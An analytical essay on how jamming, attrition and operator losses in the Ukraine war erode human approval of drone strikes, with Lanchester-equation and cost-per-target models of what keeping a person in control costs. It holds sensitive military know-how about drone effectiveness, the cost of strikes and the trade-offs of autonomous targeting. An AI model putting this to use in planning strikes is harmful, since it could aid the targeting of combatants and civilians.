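# How Cost and Attrition in War Erode Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons

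## What human control of a weapon requires in a long war

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments, lawyers and soldiers have argued for more than a decade about how much control people should keep over such weapons, and the war in Ukraine has made the question a practical one. It is a war of attrition, meaning its outcome depends mainly on which side can keep replacing its losses of people, weapons and money. Both armies fight much of it with cheap drones steered remotely by people. Keeping a person in charge of every drone takes trained operators, working radios and time, and a long war uses these up.

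In an ordinary attack, a Ukrainian crew flies an FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap attack drone that the pilot steers by watching the picture from its camera. The pilot sees a Russian truck and turns the drone towards it. A few hundred metres short of the truck, the drone flies into jamming, which is radio interference that breaks satellite navigation or the link, the radio or cable connection between a weapon and its operator. Here it breaks the link, so the pilot loses the picture and can no longer steer the drone, which is still in the air with its explosive.

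What happens next depends on whether the pilot had already picked out the truck. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes how, on many newer drones, the pilot can click on an object on the screen while the video lasts, and the drone keeps flying at it after the connection fails. This software, called terminal guidance, steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. According to the publication Trench Art, it arrived on a large scale on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

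If jamming cuts the link before the operator clicks on a target, the drone does whatever someone programmed it to do when it loses contact. It might drop to the ground, turn for home or, with the right software, search for a target by itself. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about that last option.

### Degrees of control

Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by a person's role in the decision to strike. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the three standard grades. Under per-strike approval, often called "human in the loop", the weapon may use force only after a person has authorised that strike. Under supervised autonomy, or "human on the loop", the weapon strikes without approval while a person watches and can stop it. With no supervision, or "human out of the loop", the weapon selects and strikes targets, and nobody can intervene. The article's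 example of supervised autonomy is Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone that attacks incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception.

Russia's V2U drone is the best candidate for a weapon with no supervision. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026), who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, judged that Russia has "likely fielded" the V2U and that it is fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts that an operator would need. The missing parts would prove little by themselves, since a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates has no operator either. But Bondar also cites the drones' behaviour. They appeared to pick out targets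 independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings.

The truck strike counts as per-strike approval if the pilot clicked in time, but that approval can be out of date by the time the drone hits. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, March 2025) reports that the range at which drones recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone approaches at 25 metres a second and loses its link at the moment of lock-on. The time without human control then grows from 12 seconds to 40, or to 80 at the longest range. Not much changes around a truck in 12 seconds, but in 80 seconds an ambulance can pull up beside it, and the pilot has no way to call the drone off.

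### Navigating, steering and choosing

Manufacturers and reporters call a drone "autonomous" when software does any of three different jobs. The first is navigating to an area without a pilot or satellite signals, for instance by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The second is steering to a target a person has chosen, as in the truck strike. The third is autonomous target selection, in which the weapon itself chooses what to strike, within whatever limits someone set before launch.

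These jobs go wrong in different ways. Bad navigation puts a drone over the wrong field. Bad steering can make it miss a target that its operator chose well. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Bad selection means that the weapon attacks something no person decided to attack. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had worked out how to make it tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

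Recognition software makes it easy to confuse steering a weapon with choosing its target. A program that draws a box around a truck and waits for the pilot's click leaves the choice to the pilot, but much the same program can be set to attack whatever it boxes, so that it also selects the target. An army can therefore be closer to autonomous selection than its current practice suggests, and some developers say so. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard described the current stage as "task-level autonomy" and listed tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. A colleague said that both sides already had the capability for fuller autonomy but were not yet using it widely.

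In news reports, "autonomous" can refer to different jobs, such as navigating or choosing targets. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. That system may only navigate without satellites, which leaves open who chose the targets. Kryzhanivska also makes the much bigger claim that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

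The distinction also matters for cost. CSIS put the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with "autonomous navigation", which in its usage includes the final approach to the target, though people still chose the targets. If those figures are roughly right, armies can get much of what they hope to gain from autonomy while people keep choosing the targets, and the case for letting weapons choose has to rest on the remaining gain.

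### What approval needs, and what the war does to it

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, considers per-strike approval "effectively dead". In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (August 2026), he lists three assumptions behind it: that there will be a communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare.

Jamming directly disrupts the link between operator and weapon. Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts operators off from their drones, and the operator's role in an attack often ends once the drone locks on to a target. Attrition weakens the link more slowly, by destroying equipment. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost most of its vehicles, launch sites,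 antennas and communications gear to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit.

Operators also have less time to decide. A pilot who expects to lose the video feed near the target has to choose before that point, from further away and with a worse view. It is unclear how much worse. According to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, which is half the combat range in the CSIS report. If the manufacturer is right, some pilots who choose early cannot recognise what they are choosing. Attrition also reduces the time for each decision by increasing the number of targets. Attack drones can cost as little as $400, and a defender who must approve every interception during a mass attack will not have time to approve them all.

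Operators have less attention to give each target as their numbers fall and targets multiply. Another brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief, and Ukrainian frontline units work at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment, can identify up to 12,000 items a week, or more than one a minute, day and night. People still validate the targets, but it is unclear how carefully they can check each one at that pace.

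Some of these are worst-case figures (one terrible week, a program at full capacity), and Carey's claim is narrower than the word "dead" suggests. In the Lieber Institute post, Carey concedes that approval still works in quieter areas and on drones controlled through an optical fibre, which can't be jammed. Carey denies only that approval can be the main safeguard, because electronic warfare removes the conditions it needs. This seems hasty, because fibre-optic drones are more than a minor exception. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies were scaling up their use in 2025 because they worked under jamming, while machine vision was still unreliable. Carey's argument is stronger on time and attention, since even a perfect connection doesn't give a tired operator more of either.

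### When approval means something

A person can approve every strike and still control very little. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, gives this as a reason to drop the language of loops altogether. DiNapoli objects that "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. In the article's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to switch it on, but merely on the loop if it includes only the management of speed and distance. The same ambiguity applies to a commander who launches a group of drones at a patch of woodland.

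DiNapoli would replace it with meaningful human control. Definitions vary, but the core idea is that a person has enough information, time and power over the weapon to make the decision their own. Carey's conditions are close to what this requires in practice. The link gives the person information and the power to stop the weapon, and attention lets them turn that information into a judgement. An analyst who approves a target every minute does not meet this standard, despite being "in the loop". Carey calls such cases "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature", and would have commanders make the human decision before launch by setting maps and time windows.

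Official language is vaguer. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that this doesn't specify what is appropriate under jamming. Carey quotes a British armed forces minister as saying both that there must be a human in the loop and that it must be possible to take the human out "when required".

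Even real human control does not make a strike lawful. FPV pilots see what they are about to hit, yet Russian crews hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Human control gives a court someone to hold responsible and makes restraint possible, but does not guarantee it.

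### Costly, or untenable?

Carey holds that human approval of each strike is already finished as the main safeguard. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War and CSIS, however, describe a battlefield where autonomy is partial and operators still choose the targets. "We're very far from killer robots," Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025). Campaigners and many governments instead treat human control as a legal and moral requirement, whatever the burden.

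Many states support that last position, but no treaty adopts it. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives the count as of November 2026, halfway through a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended with a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is unsettled, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

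The analysts' assessment is from the first half of 2025 and has become dated. Even then, the Institute for the Study of War noted reports of a Russian swarm drone that needed no operator to authorise its strikes, and Bondar's 2026 judgement on the V2U goes further. Small Wars Journal also relays a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim and officially fields no such weapon. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, which suggests that it does not lead them yet.

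Much of this disagreement comes from running together two claims about what attrition does to human control.

The weak version of the claim is that attrition makes human control costly. If so, a force that approves each strike will spend more drones, operators or money per target than a similar force that doesn't, and will have a worse cost-exchange ratio (what one side spends on an attack or a defence, divided by what it makes the other side spend or lose). It would be evidence against this claim if drones aimed by people, with fibre-optic or terminal guidance, did as well for the money as drones that choose their own targets. Some extra cost seems very likely, but how much is uncertain.

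The strong version of the claim is that attrition makes human control untenable, so forces that keep it lose. This depends on three further conditions. The gap in cost must be large enough to change which side runs out first. There must be no cheaper way of keeping a person in charge that would close the gap. And the savings must outweigh the harm from wrong strikes, meaning strikes on civilians, on one's own side, or on decoys and other worthless objects. The best evidence for the strong version would be a force that gave up human approval and gained a lasting advantage over a comparable enemy that kept it. Evidence against it would be a force that kept approval through years of heavy losses and held its ground, or a finding that unsupervised weapons destroy no more for their cost than supervised ones.

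An army's use of autonomous weapons doesn't prove that it would lose if it kept human operators. Bondar reports that Russia still uses the V2U despite civilian casualties, but this shows only what Russia will tolerate. The effect of removing operators is also hard to isolate, because both armies adopted jamming, fibre-optic links and terminal guidance at roughly the same time. The strong claim, that an army must give up operators or lose, could be true for an interceptor with seconds to respond to a mass attack but false for a drone chasing a truck.

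## Estimating the cost of human control with Lanchester's equations

If human control makes each drone crew less effective, a force can try to make up the difference with more crews. How many more it needs depends on how well numbers can substitute for effectiveness in battle. Most attempts to work this out start from a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. The equations are crude and fit real battles badly, but they can be used to estimate how much fighting strength a force loses by keeping humans in control, and to help work out what would make that control untenable.

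### The square law and the linear law

Suppose two forces, A and B, are fighting, and let the same letters stand for the number of units each has left. Each of A's units destroys *a* enemy units per day, and each of B's destroys *b*. So

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The first equation gives A's losses per day: the number of enemy units times what each one destroys. Dividing it by the second removes time and leaves dA/dB = bB/(aA), or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

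aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant is positive, B can fall to zero but A can't, so A wins a fight to the finish. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls aA² a force's fighting strength. It is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit and to the square of the number of units, hence the name "square law". In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins because having twice as many units multiplies its strength by four, while green's greater effectiveness multiplies its strength by only three.

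The square law needs a particular kind of battle. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) gives the conditions: the two forces are exposed to each other, every unit can target the enemy directly, and nobody gets reinforcements. Artillery firing blind into a wood doesn't meet them. The chance that a shell hits anyone depends on how many people are in the wood, so each side's losses depend on both sides' numbers:

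dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

(Here *a* and *b* are much smaller, because they include the chance that a blind shot lands on something.) Dividing now gives dA/dB = b/a, and therefore

aA − bB = constant

Under this "linear law", strength is effectiveness times numbers, not numbers squared, and the greens in MacKay's example win. Lanchester thought ancient hand-to-hand combat also gave a linear result, since a soldier with a sword fights one opponent at a time while the extra men wait behind.

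According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), a small increase in numbers can make up for a lack of skill under the square law, but not under the linear law.

### RAND's argument for mass

A recent argument for cheap robotic weapons relies on the square law. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, recommends, among other things, that the US military look for uses of AI that "leverage mass". According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report illustrates the point with the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War, which had roughly a 9-to-1 edge in lethality over the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have offset that edge, because three squared is nine.

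ScienceBlog also describes a modern version, in which 950 cheap drones face 300 superb autonomous fighters with the same 9-to-1 edge, and the drones win "every time". The arithmetic is right under the square law. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, against the drones' 950², or 902,500, and about 304 drones survive. Under the linear law, however, the fighters' strength is 2,700 against 950, and they win with about 194 left. The claim that the drones win "every time" therefore assumes that the square law applies to air combat.

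The argument also depends on price. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so three of the robotic fighters would cost about 64 per cent of one J-20. In the past, the side relying on numbers had to outspend its enemy to overcome an advantage like the Me 262's, but with robots it might spend less than its enemy.

### Adding human control

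For fighter aircraft the natural unit is the aircraft. An FPV drone is different because it blows up when it reaches its target. It is ammunition, and the units that fight, suffer losses and need replacing are the crews. A crew's effectiveness is then

a = strikes attempted per day × chance that a strike succeeds

Strictly, a "success" here must mean putting an enemy crew out of action. Most strikes hit trucks and infantry, so a careful calculation would also estimate how much each of those losses weakens the enemy's crews.

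The units should be crews, even though there are many more drones. MacKay warns against a similar mistake, in which planners give each of 20 tanks a "fighting power" of 30, add 1,000 soldiers and call the result 1,600 units. Squaring that total also squares the tanks' effectiveness, which should count only once. A crew with ten drones should likewise count as one unit. The extra drones raise *a* if they let the crew attack more often. Otherwise they have no effect until the crew flies them.

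Suppose that under jamming, human control leaves each crew with a fraction *q* of the effectiveness it would have if its weapons could complete strikes on their own. Under the square law, the force's strength drops from aA² to qaA², and restoring it takes 1/√q times as many crews. Under the linear law, it takes 1/q times as many. If approval halves both the number of strikes a crew attempts and the chance that each succeeds, then q is 0.25, and the force needs twice as many crews under the square law and four times as many under the linear law.

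| Effectiveness left under human control (q) | Crews needed, square law | Crews needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 3.16 times | 10 times |

CSIS's success rates for drones without software to guide the final approach (terminal guidance) are about 0.13 to 0.29 times the rates for drones with it. A q of 0.25 is therefore realistic for a pilot who steers by hand all the way to the target. But people chose the targets in both cases, so terminal guidance removes most of that penalty without removing human approval.

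The q for approval itself compares a drone that a person has locked on to a target with a drone that finds its own target. If the pilot can see the target before the jamming starts, q is probably close to 1. It is close to 0 where the link fails earlier, because the pilot cannot approve a target. The equations use an average q for the whole front, which would hide this difference.

A force can also reduce the penalty by protecting some of its crews from jamming. MacKay shows that a force of mixed units fights as if every unit had the average effectiveness. Suppose half the crews fly drones on optical fibre, with q at 1, and the other half fly by radio, with q at 0.25. The average q is 0.625, so the force needs 26 per cent more crews under the square law, compared with 100 per cent more if all of them fly by radio.

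The number of extra crews needed depends on the enemy. If B's crews suffer the same loss of effectiveness, the two factors cancel and neither side needs extra crews.

### Steady replacement

Lanchester's original battles end when one side runs out of units. In a war of attrition, both sides keep sending new ones. If A receives *r* new crews a day and B receives *s*, the equations become

dA/dt = r − bB

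dB/dt = s − aA

MacKay notes that equations with reinforcement are still easy to solve. At A = s/a and B = r/b, new arrivals exactly cover the losses on both sides. If we measure each force by its distance from that balance point, the original pair of equations returns. The balance is unstable: the quantity √a(A − s/a) − √b(B − r/b) grows exponentially, at a rate k = √(ab), and never changes sign. If it starts positive, A wins. Writing A₀ and B₀ for the initial forces and rearranging, the condition for A to win is

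√a (r + kA₀) > √b (s + kB₀)

The initial crews have the same effect as if they arrived gradually over 1/k days. In a war much longer than that, they matter little compared with the replacements, and the condition simplifies to √a r > √b s, or ar² > bs². This is the square law with replacement rates in place of crew numbers. A force that keeps human control therefore needs 1/√q times as many new crews every day.

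Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew on either side normally puts one enemy crew out of action every 50 days. Both sides start with 100 crews, and B trains 10 new ones a day. If A's crews are just as effective, A also needs 10 a day. If human control cuts A's effectiveness to a quarter, A needs 21 a day, one of them because of the initial forces. If fire is unaimed on both sides, the linear rule also applies to the training rates, and A would need 40 a day in the long run.

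A rich country that prepares well could meet the one-off expense of starting a war with twice as many crews. But replacing losses with twice as many new crews every day means running twice as many training schools for as long as the war lasts.

### Losing sight of the target

A fixed q overstates the effectiveness of a force that can't see what it is shooting at. The American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman devised a better model for this case in the 1960s to describe guerrilla ambushes. In his model, the guerrillas can see the soldiers on the road and aim at them, while the soldiers fire back into the forest at random.

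Let A be the force that has lost sight of its enemy, and suppose that B's crews are hiding in some of L possible places. A random shot finds a crew with probability B/L, so

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA × (B/L)

Dividing and integrating as before, we find that A wins if aA² is greater than 2bLB. If A could aim its fire, aA² would only have to be greater than bB². A therefore needs √(2L/B) times as many crews when it can't see the enemy's. If 100 enemy crews are hiding in 5,000 possible dugouts and cellars, A needs ten times as many.

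At the start, one shot in fifty hits a crew, equivalent to a q of 0.02. If q stayed constant, about seven times as many crews would be needed. Ten times as many are needed because the surviving enemies get harder to find as their numbers fall.

MacKay concludes that tanks should spread out and hide, perhaps within the edge of a wood, to force the enemy to fire without aiming. Jamming can also force remote pilots who depend on a video feed to fire without aiming. I think this is the best case for autonomous target selection in any of these models. The drone's camera keeps working after the link fails, so software that recognised targets reliably would restore aimed fire.

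The result then depends on how reliably the weapon identifies its targets. A weapon that attacks whatever looks like a drone crew will sometimes attack farmers. In the standard equations those strikes are only wasted, but they can also help the enemy. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) adds a term for the recruits that insurgents gain when a government harms civilians, and finds that under some conditions more firepower can make the government lose. The paper cautions that the connection between civilian deaths and radicalism needs clear evidence. The effect also probably matters less between two regular armies, which don't get most of their soldiers through popular anger.

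### Salvos

Lanchester devised his equations for guns, and Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that drones need different ones. Guns fire more or less continuously and do their damage gradually, whereas drones arrive in salvos, each drone can do a lot of damage, and the defender can shoot some down on the way. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, worked out equations for salvos of anti-ship missiles. In their simplest form, the number of targets destroyed is the number of well-aimed incoming weapons minus the number intercepted, all divided by the number of hits needed to destroy one target.

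Suppose ten crews launch six drones each at ten vehicles. Each vehicle can stop three drones, and three hits destroy a vehicle. If all sixty drones arrive, thirty get through and destroy all ten vehicles. If human control under jamming halves the number that arrive, the defenders stop all thirty and lose no vehicles. To destroy all ten, the attacker then needs twice as many crews, a factor of 1/q, where q is the fraction of drones that still arrive. Under Lanchester's square law, the factor would be only 1/√q.

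This is closer to Lanchester than it looks. In MacKay's step-by-step version of the aimed-fire equations, for battles fought as a series of salvos without interception, the square law still holds approximately. A small loss of effectiveness matters so much in the example because of interception. Davis uses both models in different situations. Within reach of the enemy's drones, troops should follow Hughes and disperse. Once they have suppressed the drones, they can concentrate to take a position, and Lanchester applies again.

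### How well the equations fit real battles

Researchers have tested Lanchester's laws mainly on two Second World War battles, Kursk and the Ardennes, for which they have daily figures for both sides, and the laws have fitted poorly. Lucas and Turkes found in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well or did consistently better than the others. Fricker used data from the whole Ardennes campaign in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on data sets the institute had developed, and none of the tests established the square law.

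Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, found that the equations fit better when researchers leave out troops who weren't fighting that day. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, collected the scores from several such studies. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in losses that a model accounts for. In one analysis of Kursk, all three basic laws scored around 0.1. In another, which counted only the forces that were fighting, the linear law scored 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

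When researchers also divided Kursk into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals, the scores of all three laws rose to about 0.8. A model using only the average losses in each phase, with no Lanchester equation, also scored 0.8, so the equations added almost nothing to knowing what kind of fighting was going on.

Pincombe and colleagues also found that the best predictor of a side's losses at Kursk was its own strength, which supports the logarithmic law. If attrition really worked that way, extra crews would do no additional damage to the enemy, so no number of them could make up for a low q. It's hard to believe that the enemy's numbers don't matter. Other researchers have suggested that commanders matched their forces to the threat they expected, but Pincombe and colleagues reject that explanation.

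Its other finding is easier to use. The weight of ammunition that German small arms fired in a day, multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). For most of the battle, however, the amount fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present. For drones, this suggests measuring the strikes that crews fly, since the number of crews on an army's books could be very misleading.

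MacKay expects Lanchester's laws to fit historical battles poorly. A battle that met their conditions would be such a slaughter that nobody could keep good records of it, and the battles with good records are usually a series of smaller fights. This explanation may be true, but it makes the laws very hard to refute.

The equations omit much that affects human control, including geography. A force's position can matter as much as its effectiveness. MacKay shows that splitting an enemy into N equal parts and fighting them one after another cuts the enemy's strength N-fold. A force with a q of 0.25 could therefore match an equally large enemy by fighting it in four equal parts, one at a time.

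Lanchester's equations also leave out luck and morale. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, criticize the equations because in them "the winner always wins". They add random fluctuations and test the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. They find that whether the rule holds depends on how effective each side is and how many losses it will tolerate. Real armies usually stop fighting long before they lose their last unit, so a force that loses more units than it destroys can still win if its enemy gives up first.

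The equations also hold *a*, *b* and *q* constant, while real armies change their radios and jammers. And they treat all kills as equal, but a pilot who ignores a decoy and waits to hit the vehicle carrying the jammer may help their side more than a machine that hits three trucks. If people choose targets much better than software does, the true *q* could be above 1.

I would treat 1/√q and 1/q as a rough range for the extra crews. When planning, I would lean towards 1/q because the linear law did better on the most relevant Kursk data and drone crews spend much of their time hiding.

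### A tax or a cap

In every calculation so far, a force can keep human control by adding more crews. But trained operators may be harder to get than drones, in which case human control caps the size of the force.

When each operator can fly only one drone at a time, extra drones don't raise the limit on attacks. Davis calculates that one such operator can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to shoot back. A seventh drone would not allow another attack, but a second operator would. Davis also writes that Ukraine can afford to produce four million drones a year, or about 11,000 a day. If each crew flew five a day, Ukraine would need about 2,200 crews in action every day, in addition to those resting, training or recovering from wounds. With fewer crews, drones would pile up unused.

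Autonomous target selection would remove this limit, because a few people could launch as many weapons as the factories supplied. Suppose it lets each enemy crew launch nine times as many effective strikes. The enemy's strength rises ninefold, and a force that keeps human control needs three times as many crews to match it under the square law, or nine times as many under the linear law. The force would need these extra crews even if jamming did not reduce its effectiveness and its q were 1, so better radios would not remove the need for them.

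Reusable robots, such as RAND's robotic fighters, could be worse for a capped force, because each robot counts as a unit. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) illustrates the square law with an army that must be four times as effective to hold off one twice its size. Very large forces, however, can't bring all their units to bear at once. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019), strength grows with the square of numbers while forces are small, but only in proportion to numbers once they are large, so past some point each additional robot adds less than the square law would predict.

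The strong claim, that forces which keep human control lose, requires something like this cap, not just a need for more crews. Needing twice as many crews could defeat a force that was already close to losing, but a country able to train twice as many as its enemy could meet that need and win. Human control is untenable in general only if a force can't get enough crews, either because the people don't exist or can't be trained in time, or because it needs more crews than its budget can cover.

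Even a capped force won't necessarily lose. Suppose a force limited to 1,500 crews faces 1,000 enemy crews that would be its equals without the penalty. Under the square law, it needs 2,000 crews at a q of 0.25, so it loses. If terminal guidance or fibre raises q to 0.45, it needs 1,491 and narrowly survives. Under the linear law, it would need a q of at least 0.67 to survive. The strong claim therefore requires both a cap and a q that the force can't raise far enough.

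There are signs of a cap in Ukraine, where frontline units are well below strength and can lose drone operators quickly. But this shortage depends on present methods, in which many pilots fly one drone at a time. An operator who could properly supervise four drones at once, without making any of them less effective, would fully offset a q of 0.25.

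## Pricing each target destroyed, with and without an operator

The Lanchester estimates put the cost of human control in terms of crews. An army also pays for it in drones, because a pilot who loses the video picture usually loses the drone as well. The price of a drone is a poor guide to that cost, since a cheap drone that rarely hits anything can cost more per target than an expensive one that usually does. A better measure is

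cost per target destroyed = (drone + crew cost per sortie) / (chance that guidance survives × chance that a guided drone destroys the target)

A sortie is one flight. "Drone" means everything the army loses in the attack, including the battery, the explosive and any guidance computer. Guidance survives if a pilot with a working link or software on board keeps steering the drone until it arrives. The last term covers every other way to fail, such as a miss, a dud warhead or a target that survives the hit. Dividing by the two chances accounts for the failed sorties. If one in five sorties succeeds, destroying a target takes five sorties on average.

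One unit's records supply most of the values in the formula. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, describes six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay found that enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's sorties, Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent, so guidance survived on about 63 per cent. The drone hit the intended target and exploded on 43 per cent of all sorties, so a drone that kept its guidance had about a 68 per cent chance of success. Each sortie used about $500 of materiel, or about $1,160 per hit.

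About a quarter of the team's drones had a fault that stopped them taking off. If the crew can't repair any of those, the cost per drone that can take off rises from $400 to $533.

### What lost crews add

The crew cost per sortie is the cost of the crew's pay and equipment during the sortie, plus the cost of replacing the crew multiplied by the chance of losing it. That chance is significant. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) study, reports that FPV pilots must stay in one place while flying and that Russian forces systematically search for and attack them.

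Suppose an army loses one crew every 400 sorties and pays $60,000 to replace its people, vehicle and antennas. (Both numbers are invented.) Crew losses then add $150 to the cost of each sortie. They add $1,000 to the cost of each target destroyed if 15 per cent of sorties succeed, but only $200 if 75 per cent do. Better guidance saves crews as well as drones, because crews spend less time exposed for each target they destroy.

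Guidance may also make crews cheaper to replace by shortening their training. Jajcay says the basic course for Ukrainian pilots takes about five weeks, and training a highly proficient pilot takes months. CSIS reports that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. This seems optimistic for FPV drones, since the pilot usually still has to fly the drone to within sight of the target.

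### Success rates without terminal guidance

Other sources give lower success rates than Jajcay's team achieved. In Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, Robert Brovdi, then commander of the Ukrainian drone regiment Madiar's Birds, put the rate at 20 to 40 per cent for both armies. Frontline operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 per cent.

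These sources count different things. Brovdi counts a success only if the drone struck its target and someone recorded the impact. Jajcay's 43 per cent falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions that the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming. Those missions used no drones, so 43 per cent is the right figure for pricing drones. The lower figure is a better measure of how often a commander who asks for a strike gets one.

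The differences also reflect skill and jamming, so there is probably no single true rate. For a typical crew I would use 15 to 30 per cent. National totals don't help narrow this range. Шподарева (2026), in *Дрони стали головною зброєю*, reports the Ukrainian defence minister's figure of more than 800,000 verified targets hit between January and June 2026, but it covers every type of drone, including bombers that can attack repeatedly.

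### The claim of 70 to 80 per cent

CSIS reports that the "target engagement success rate" rises from 10–20 per cent under manual control to 70–80 per cent with software. These figures come from interviews. CSIS says several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct, which is some reassurance, but the companies sell the software, and agreement is weaker evidence than a count of sorties.

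CSIS also says the improvement makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed". Its own ranges imply an improvement of three and a half to eight times, so the two claims are consistent only if the success rate under manual control is near 20 per cent. A successful engagement also does not always destroy the target. CSIS notes that guided drones hit within a "reasonable" radius, so a drone may hit a tank away from its weak points and fail to destroy it.

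We can reasonably expect some improvement, because Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach only roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from further away no longer needs its link to the pilot once it is within the jammer's range. According to Kakissis, a guided FPV drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law steers itself for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units were using it by October 2026. Software also helps with moving targets, because the pilot's video can lag by two or three seconds.

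The operators Watling interviewed were much less impressed. One experienced commander's pilots would never use "pixel lock", a form of terminal guidance, while they still had a video feed, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. Most operators thought it helped against targets with a fairly regular outline, such as air defence systems, antennas and other drones.

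The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The commander was talking about pilots who still had video, while much of the benefit CSIS describes comes when jamming cuts the video. Watling also spoke to specialist drone regiments, whose pilots are presumably better than average and have less to gain from software. If a pilot flies by hand while the video lasts and locks on only when about to lose it, the module's only drawback is its price.

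Still, 70 to 80 per cent looks too high for a force like Jajcay's. If terminal guidance had rescued every sortie that the team lost to jamming and interference, and those drones had done as well as the others, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 68 per cent. The drone hit its target without exploding on about 10 per cent of sorties, so even if every drone had reached its target, only about 81 per cent would have exploded. A success rate near 80 per cent therefore leaves almost no room for dead batteries, crashes or drones that soldiers shoot down. Better manufacturing may have reduced the share of duds since.

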